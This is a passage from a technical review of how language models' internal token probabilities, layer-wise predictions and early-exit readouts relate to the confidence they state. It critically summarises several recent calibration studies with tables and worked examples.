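| Share of tokens whose distribution settles late (logit lens) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers have fewer late tokens |

The choice of lens could change the sign of a result, as it did on two of the tasks that Belrose and colleagues used to validate prediction depth. The kind of task also matters, because a late change in free text may only replace one suitable word with another, whereas a task with a fixed set of labels has the same few candidates at every layer.

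None of these studies correlates prediction depth with next-token entropy at individual tokens, which would be the most direct test of the hypothesis. Such a test would need to compare tokens of the same kind. Function words, for example, settle early under the tuned lens. If entropy is also lower or higher where function words come next, the two measures will correlate across the text even if they are unrelated within each class of words.

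### Calibration before the last layer

If the last layers mainly turned evidence into an accurate level of confidence, calibration should be best at the last layer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. It compared the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer with how often that answer was right. Calibration in English improved with depth up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model built for many languages.

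A better match at an earlier layer can have a trivial cause. In the 15-language test set, Aya's average confidence at the last layer was 77%, but its accuracy was only 49%. If confidence in the final answer rises through the network, it has to pass through 49% on the way, and average confidence will match average accuracy at that point even if the layer has no special information about which answers are right. AUROC helps to separate the two explanations, because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers:

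| Source of the confidence score | LLaMA3: calibration error | LLaMA3: AUROC | Aya: calibration error | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| Last layer, after fitting a correction curve | 20.2% | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.68 |

In Aya, the earlier layer ranks answers no better than the last one, and fitting a curve to the last layer's confidence reduces the error much more than switching layers does. The improvement from switching therefore seems to come from rescaling the confidence values. In LLaMA3, the earlier layer ranks answers clearly better, so the last layers seem to lose or obscure some of the information about whether an answer is right. However, the LLaMA3 average includes a doubtful result for Chinese, where accuracy was 23%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault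 in the prompts or the scoring.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English fits the last layers to English output, which makes the model less confident in other languages. Their best method averages the better-calibrated layers for each language separately. It cut error from 22.4% to 6.0% in LLaMA3 and from 23.5% to 6.1% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

The gains were less consistent when LLaMA3 wrote out its answers. On school mathematics problems in Bengali, where it was right 18% of the time, one measure of confidence had a calibration error of 66% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. But layer 23 had the lowest error of any layer on those same questions. When Zhou and colleagues instead used separate data to choose one layer for all languages, the average error outside English fell from 38% to 25%, and the error in English rose from 15% to 18%.

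Calibration at intermediate depths also depends on whether a model has been trained to make predictions there. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines the effect of stopping recursive language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, before they reach full depth. In models trained to predict only at full depth, the best corrective temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shorter depth, so the early predictions were all overconfident by a similar amount. At full depth it dropped to about 1, which means no correction was needed. In models trained at varying depths, it stayed near 1 at every depth. The improvement at full depth therefore seems to come from training the output step there, not from calibration improving gradually with depth.

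### Early exit as a practical test

Early-exit methods emit a token from an intermediate layer if a readout there is confident enough. For this to work, confidence at that layer has to predict that the remaining layers won't change the answer. That can be true even if the model's final predictions are confident for tokens that settle late.

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how well this works in three instruct models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Halfway through the network, a trained readout similar to the tuned lens proposes a token. If the token's probability is above a threshold, the model emits it, and otherwise runs the remaining layers. Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if it belonged to the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the full model's probability. For each kind of text, he chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early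 tokens were acceptable. These are the results for the smallest of the three models:

| Kind of text | Threshold | Tokens emitted early |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 67% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 57% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 22% |
| Explanations with fixed instructions | 0.91 | 19% |
| Python code | 0.93 | 29% |
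| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 8% |

An intermediate probability of 0.8 is therefore more than enough for arithmetic by this standard but far too low for Chinese. This need not contradict the finding that earlier layers are better calibrated outside English, because Zhou and colleagues tested whether the final answer was right, while Kaplan tested whether an early token was acceptable to the full model. Kaplan also took the readout at half depth, well before the layers that did best in the multilingual study.

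Within a single kind of text, the share of acceptable tokens rose steadily with the readout's confidence in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share went from 6% in the least confident tenth to 92% in the most confident tenth for English prose, and from 32% to 99% for arithmetic. Kaplan got almost the same results whether he measured confidence by the top probability, the margin between the top two tokens or the entropy. In another test, on a 24-layer model, he compared the confidence rule with running the full network at fixed intervals, using the same amount of compute. The text had a perplexity (the exponential of the full model's average log loss) of 3.2 with the confidence rule and 14.4 with fixed intervals, so confidence helped to pick out the tokens for which the model could safely stop early.

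Measurements of the hidden states alone did much worse. The similarity between the states of neighbouring layers had a rank correlation of between −0.12 and 0.11 with acceptability, and selecting tokens by this similarity worked no better than chance. A hidden state that has nearly stopped changing direction therefore doesn't indicate that the prediction has settled. A linear classifier on the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for confidence computed through the unembedding matrix.

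That calculation produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so it takes as much compute as 2.4 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.2 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only 24. Kaplan estimated that with a threshold of 0.85, the 7-billion-parameter model would run 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast, depending on the text. Timings on a laptop at similar exit rates were within about 2% of the estimates.

Hu used prediction depth to estimate how much a method could save if it always detected when a token had settled. In the five models that use all their parameters for every token, the layers after the average settling point held 7% to 24% of the parameters. These figures come from the logit lens, which tends to detect settling later than a trained readout. Kaplan's method also accepts tokens that differ from the full model's first choice, so it can save more than Hu's estimate.

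Acceptable tokens don't guarantee a right answer. Kaplan gave the three models 60 new arithmetic problems, with these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Both thresholds are much stricter than seemed necessary for arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B, 87% of the readout's proposals on arithmetic problems were acceptable, the highest share for any kind of text. But a response has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five contain the answer, so errors in those five barely affect the average. The standard for an acceptable proposal is also lenient where the full model is uncertain, because the model's 90% set then includes many tokens. Just before a digit, several digits may be acceptable even though only one is right.

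These failures don't show how often the readout was confident about a wrong digit, because emitting tokens early can cause errors in other ways. The model has to approximate the information that later tokens would have taken from the skipped layers, and each unsuitable token becomes part of the context for the next. In one response, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that did not appear in the problem, and then began repeating itself. To test whether the readout itself is overconfident about answers, one could apply it to text written by the full model and check only the tokens that state the result.

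## From token probabilities to the confidence a model states

People who ask a chat assistant a question want to know whether the whole answer is right, and often their only evidence is the assistant's own statement of confidence, such as "90% sure". Two steps separate the next-token distribution from that statement. The model arrives at an answer, sometimes long before writing it, and then generates the statement of confidence as ordinary text. Information about uncertainty can be lost at either step.

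### When an answer stops changing across tokens

A model that reasons before answering may favour one answer well before that answer appears. An obvious test is to stop the model partway and let it finish. With greedy decoding this test is useless, because restarting from any point on the path reproduces the same ending, and the answer would seem fixed from the first token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, used the model's probabilities instead. After each generated token, they computed how probable the model made a continuation that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", adding up the probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer. The difference in logs is

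δ = log P(continues with "yes") − log P(continues with "no").

"Yes" has a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)) of the two answers' combined probability, which is 50% when δ = 0 and 88% when δ = 2.

The onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text. The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset at which δ has a magnitude of at least 2 and favours the final answer, and after which the favoured answer does not change. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset. Suppose δ is −1, 0.5, 2.5, 1.2 and 3 after the first five tokens, where positive values favour "yes", and "yes" becomes readable at the sixth token. The commitment time is then token 3, and the lead is 3 tokens.

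The definition resembles prediction depth, but it is measured across generated tokens instead of layers. Every value of δ comes from complete passes through the network, so a long lead doesn't show whether the model's prediction of any single token settled in an early or a late layer.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in short templates that ended with a verdict:

| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Right answers |
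|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 100% |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 100% |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 100% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 84% |

The mean leads fell to between 13.7 and 20.8 tokens when the threshold rose from 2 to 8. Zhang and colleagues also found positive leads in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B.

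The median lead on the even-or-odd task was 10 tokens, and the favoured answer switched more than four times on average before it settled. For many of these questions, the model had probably just written the answer in another form, which makes the leads less surprising. The third line of the basic template gives the total and the fourth states whether it is even, so a human reader can work out the verdict roughly ten tokens before the program finds it.

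The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference. The favoured answer stopped changing after only five or six tokens, probably before the model had written out either sum. A default lean towards one answer could explain part of this, since it would look like early commitment whenever that answer was also the final one.

The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before stating it. The overall mean implies that it settled on right answers about 33 tokens before stating them. Wrong answers therefore settled later across tokens, as they tend to do across layers, but eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

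A linear readout of the hidden state after layer 21 (of 36) recovered δ with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 on new examples of the same kind. When Zhang and colleagues fitted readouts on the other versions of the task and tested them on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A single layer-21 readout fitted on all the versions brought it back to 0.95. The hidden state therefore contains δ under each prompt, but a readout fitted on one wording can't be relied on with another.

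Pushing along the readout's direction also did not give control over the answer. The strongest push, at layer 24, moved δ the intended way by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6. The favoured answer switched in 1.6% of cases, and no written answer changed. The direction that best predicts a quantity may be the wrong one to push along to change it, as with the birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues.

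### Wrong answers with probability on the right one

Under greedy decoding, a model can give a wrong answer even when most of its probability lies on different wordings of the right one. To find such cases, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted names for the right answer, measured at the point where the answer begins. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" has 0.131 and "St" has 0.115, for a total of about 0.5. But greedy decoding picks "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.312 is the highest of any single token.

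Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer's total probability is at least 0.2. "Commitment" here refers to the token at which the model starts its answer, not to a preference that has stopped changing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama instruct models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. Between 16% and 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families.

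Those percentages overstate how often the models had the right answer available. In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the first token could have begun the right answer, but the model continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Levine". Failures at the first token, as with "Mos", made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers.

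The scoring may also inflate the figures. An answer counted as right only if it contained one of the listed names, so a right answer in an unlisted form would be counted as a good first token followed by a wrong continuation. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so they could produce more of these unlisted forms, which might explain part of the rise with size.

The probability of the most probable right token helps show how much the spread over wordings matters. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 instruct model, it averaged 0.26 in first-token failures and 0.78 in right answers that also had a total of at least 0.2. Much of this gap is built into the comparison, because greedy decoding always picks a right token with a probability above 0.5, so such a token can't appear among the failures.

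A more informative measure is the share of the right answer's total probability that falls on its most probable token. Among first-token failures, this share was 0.76 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama instruct model, 0.99 in the 70-billion-parameter one and 1.00 in Qwen2.5-72B. The largest instruct models spread hardly any of the right answer's probability over other wordings, and the wrong token was more probable. On average, the wrong token's probability was 1.13 times the right answer's total in the smallest instruct models and 1.45 to 1.65 times in the largest. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a decoder could add up the probabilities of the wordings before choosing, but with ratios like these, many of the errors would remain.

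In instruct models, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training produces more confident errors, and it shows that part of the change occurs at the first token of the answer.

### Uncertainty in failed chains of reasoning

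A model can go wrong early in a long chain of reasoning. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the chain best predicts a wrong answer. They calculated the mean and maximum of five token-level measures, including entropy and the margin between the top two tokens, over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict failure and compared it with one that used the whole chain.

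Their measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high when a classifier finds most failures with few false alarms, and a random classifier scores about the failure rate. If some opening stretch of the chain scored higher than the whole chain, they called the failures "committed" and the best-scoring length the commitment point. If the whole chain scored highest, they called the failures "persistent uncertainty". Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 were classed as committed and 9 as persistent uncertainty. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 122 billion parameters.

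The evidence for two kinds of failure is weaker than this suggests. Thoria and colleagues report that the gain from stopping early was positive in all 14 committed cases, but they classified cases as committed because the gain was positive. Choosing the best of several lengths also makes a positive gain more likely by chance. The pooled gain was only 0.013, and the confidence interval included zero for most of the committed cases.

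A peak at 400 tokens doesn't show that the model's answer was fixed by then. Averages over a long chain include many routine tokens, which could hide an early signal even if the answer could still change. One could test this by resampling the rest of the chain from various points and checking how often the final answer changes.

Under the two-group account, a model that has committed to a wrong path will repeat the same wrong answer across samples, so token-level uncertainty should add most to sample agreement in those cases. On 198 graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 samples had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the token-level measures. Adding the token-level measures to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma4-31B, the one model in the committed group, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two Qwen models in the other group. This is the opposite of the predicted order,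 but the differences are within the noise.

### The answer token after reasoning

By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the probability of the answer token may no longer carry useful information. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and judged whether prompts were safe. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of responses, but the smallest model answered only 67% of the common-sense questions correctly.

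To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model's answer matched the substituted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability still close to 1. The answer token's probability therefore seems to measure how clearly the preceding text points to that answer. Uncertainty about the question would appear as differences in reasoning across several responses, so it can't be detected from a single response.

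This also explains why rewarding right answers doesn't repair calibration. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the responses a model already produces, and almost none of these have a moderate probability on the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore changed the loss on the answer token alone. If the answer is right, the target is that answer, and if it is wrong, the target is an even split among all the options. For Qwen3-8B on the common-sense questions, the results were:

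| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 16.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the changed loss | 82.4% | 10.6% |

The supervised model had the best calibration, but it also answered without reasoning first. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of leaving out the text that makes the answer token so predictable.

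### How researchers elicit and score stated confidence

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model read a question and its own earlier answer, then choose one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) through "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Other prompts call for a number from 0 to 100.

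Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, score stated confidence in three ways. Besides AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence before averaging the gap to accuracy, they use the Brier score. This is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider a model that is right on 60 of 100 questions:

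| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% for every answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1 |

The first model has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence is no use for deciding which answers to check. The third model's stated confidence can be used to identify every error, even though the model looks poorly calibrated.

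Many instruct models behave as in the second row. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether they are right or wrong. Entropy computed from the logits in a single pass separated right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence did. But stated confidence also depends on the prompt and the model. Gemma 3 27B, given a list of confidence phrases like the one above, used both ends of the scale and had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

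### How a model computes the confidence it states

The result for Gemma comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the most detailed study of the mechanism so far. They asked whether a model works out its confidence only when a prompt requests it, or forms it while processing the answer and retrieves it later. Their prompts gave the question and answer, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating, and then a colon, after which the model stated its confidence. Because the request comes after the line break, it can't affect what the model computes there.

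Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" vector at the line break changed the confidence Gemma stated, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same intervention at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the control position, right after the line break, had no effect.

A second experiment swapped hidden states between questions. Inserting the line-break state from a question with low stated confidence lowered the model's stated confidence on a different question, and inserting one from a high-confidence question raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The line-break state therefore carries some information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

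Kumaran and colleagues then traced the route by blocking attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon couldn't attend to the question or answer, about 10% of the stated digits changed, the same as in a control. When it couldn't attend to the line break, up to 21% changed. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer, at earlier layers, changed about 20%. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But nearly four fifths of the digits stayed the same under each of these blocks, so the model must have other routes, and the researchers don't claim this is the only one.

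Stated confidence was only loosely related to token probabilities. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of its variance, a correlation of 0.32. The hidden state at the line break at layer 40 explained 38%. The last hidden state at the position just before the answer produces the distribution over the answer's first token, but interventions at that position had no effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore doesn't seem to be derived from the signals that produced that token, including the entropy of the distribution.

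Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The comparison of 10% with 38% is lopsided, since a hidden state has thousands of components and can encode the topic or the type of answer along with any assessment of quality. Stated confidence was also slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. So some of what stated confidence adds to token probability must be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

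*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a result that may help explain why the stated number runs too high. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the direction for calibration in the residual stream is perpendicular to the one for stated confidence, so a model could hold accurate information about its chances of being right without using it in the number it states. However, two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular anyway.

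Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components responsible for overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and kept the cases where the model's stated confidence then fell sharply. By comparing the two versions, they traced the difference in confidence to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle and late layers. The sets they found for three collections of questions overlapped heavily.

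These cases are odd because the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong answer. The components may respond to whether the model would have given an answer itself, which is related to overconfidence but distinct from it.

Adjusting the ten highest-ranked components on PopQA, a set of factual questions, cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model. In the Llama model, replacing their outputs with averages cut it from 0.57 to 0.02, with a Brier score of 0.16. A model that is right a fifth of the time and states 20% confidence for every answer would get almost the same ECE and Brier score as the Llama model. The result therefore shows that the components can lower the stated confidence, but showing that they make it more informative would require an AUROC.

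### Training models to state better confidence

Training can change stated confidence much more than prompting does. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the stated confidence p:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong.

If a model states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is 2qp − p². This is highest at p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. On factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

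Rescaling with a single fitted temperature, a simple correction applied after the fact, didn't achieve this. In a separate comparison, 88.5% of the untrained model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5. That share fell to 69.4% with rescaling and to 3.2% with training.

To see what training had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the model writes its confidence, and grouped the decoded digits into low, middle and high. Before training, the final layer put most of the probability on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for many wrong answers. Training hardly changed the overall geometry of the hidden states at that position in any layer, as measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarity of representations. They conclude that the model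 already had a signal of its reliability before training, and that training improved a late-stage mapping from this signal to the stated number.

That reading is plausible and fits the sequence in Gemma, where the information forms at one position and the model turns it into words at another. The evidence that the change happens late is weaker. Given the limits of the logit lens, a change that began earlier might also appear late. The similarity measure mostly reflects the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it could miss a small but important change in other directions.

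The same study trained another version to insert an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. Right answers without the marker earned the highest reward, and wrong answers without it earned the lowest. Here the hidden states did change progressively in the late layers, so this behaviour seems to need more than a better mapping. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line also rose from 59% to almost 100%, which could account for much of the accuracy gain.

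Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. Suppose a model tries the same problem eight times and succeeds six times. The target for the first statement is the success rate, 0.75, in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this training cut expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems by 52.5% relative to the best method that states confidence only once.

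With a squared-error reward, training the first confidence statement on individual outcomes has the same optimum as training it on the group average, because a model that has seen only the question does best by stating its average chance of success. The researchers describe training on individual outcomes as a mismatch, but the group average may help because it is a less noisy signal of that chance.

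Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state its uncertainty, using entropy as the target. They sampled several answers to each question, computed an entropy from how widely the answers differed in meaning, and converted it to a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. Before training, the model's stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.03 with this target, so it contained almost no information about how much the model's answers varied. After training, the correlation was 0.67, and ECE had fallen from 42% to 7.2%.

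On school arithmetic, which was not part of the training, the entropy target reduced ECE from 32% to 3.15%. A model trained on right and wrong outcomes had an ECE of 33%. Both models had an AUROC of 0.67, so training on entropy brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on the new task, but did not make it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Late settling and the user's view

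A user who reads "90% sure" can't tell whether the answer's tokens settled in early or late layers. No study covered here has measured how an answer's prediction depth relates to the confidence the model then states, but the known links are weak. In Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities correlated at 0.32 with stated confidence. Even if prediction depth correlated at 0.5 with token probability, and had no other connection to stated confidence, depth and stated confidence would correlate at only 0.16, and depth would account for less than 3% of the variance in stated confidence.

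Reasoning weakens the connection further. If the answer token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written, the layer at which the token settles depends on how the network copies. An answer token that settles late after a long chain of reasoning could be as routine as the second "plasma" in GPT-2 XL.

The confidence phrase is also a prediction, with its own entropy and its own settling layer. Both are easy to confuse with the confidence that the phrase expresses. If a model gives "Likely" a probability of 0.99, the next-token entropy is close to zero, but the phrase still expresses doubt about the answer. If another model splits its probability almost evenly between "Likely" and "Almost certain", greedy decoding shows the user only one of them. Settling on the phrase at an early layer would not make the answer more reliable in either case.

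If Guo and colleagues are right about the late-layer mapping, a model can contain a usable signal of its own reliability and still state 95% for nearly everything. A stated 90% can then mean quite different things in a model trained for calibration and in an ordinary instruct model, and the user can't tell from the reply which kind of model wrote it. To interpret the number, the user needs a record of how often that model was right when it stated 90% on similar questions.
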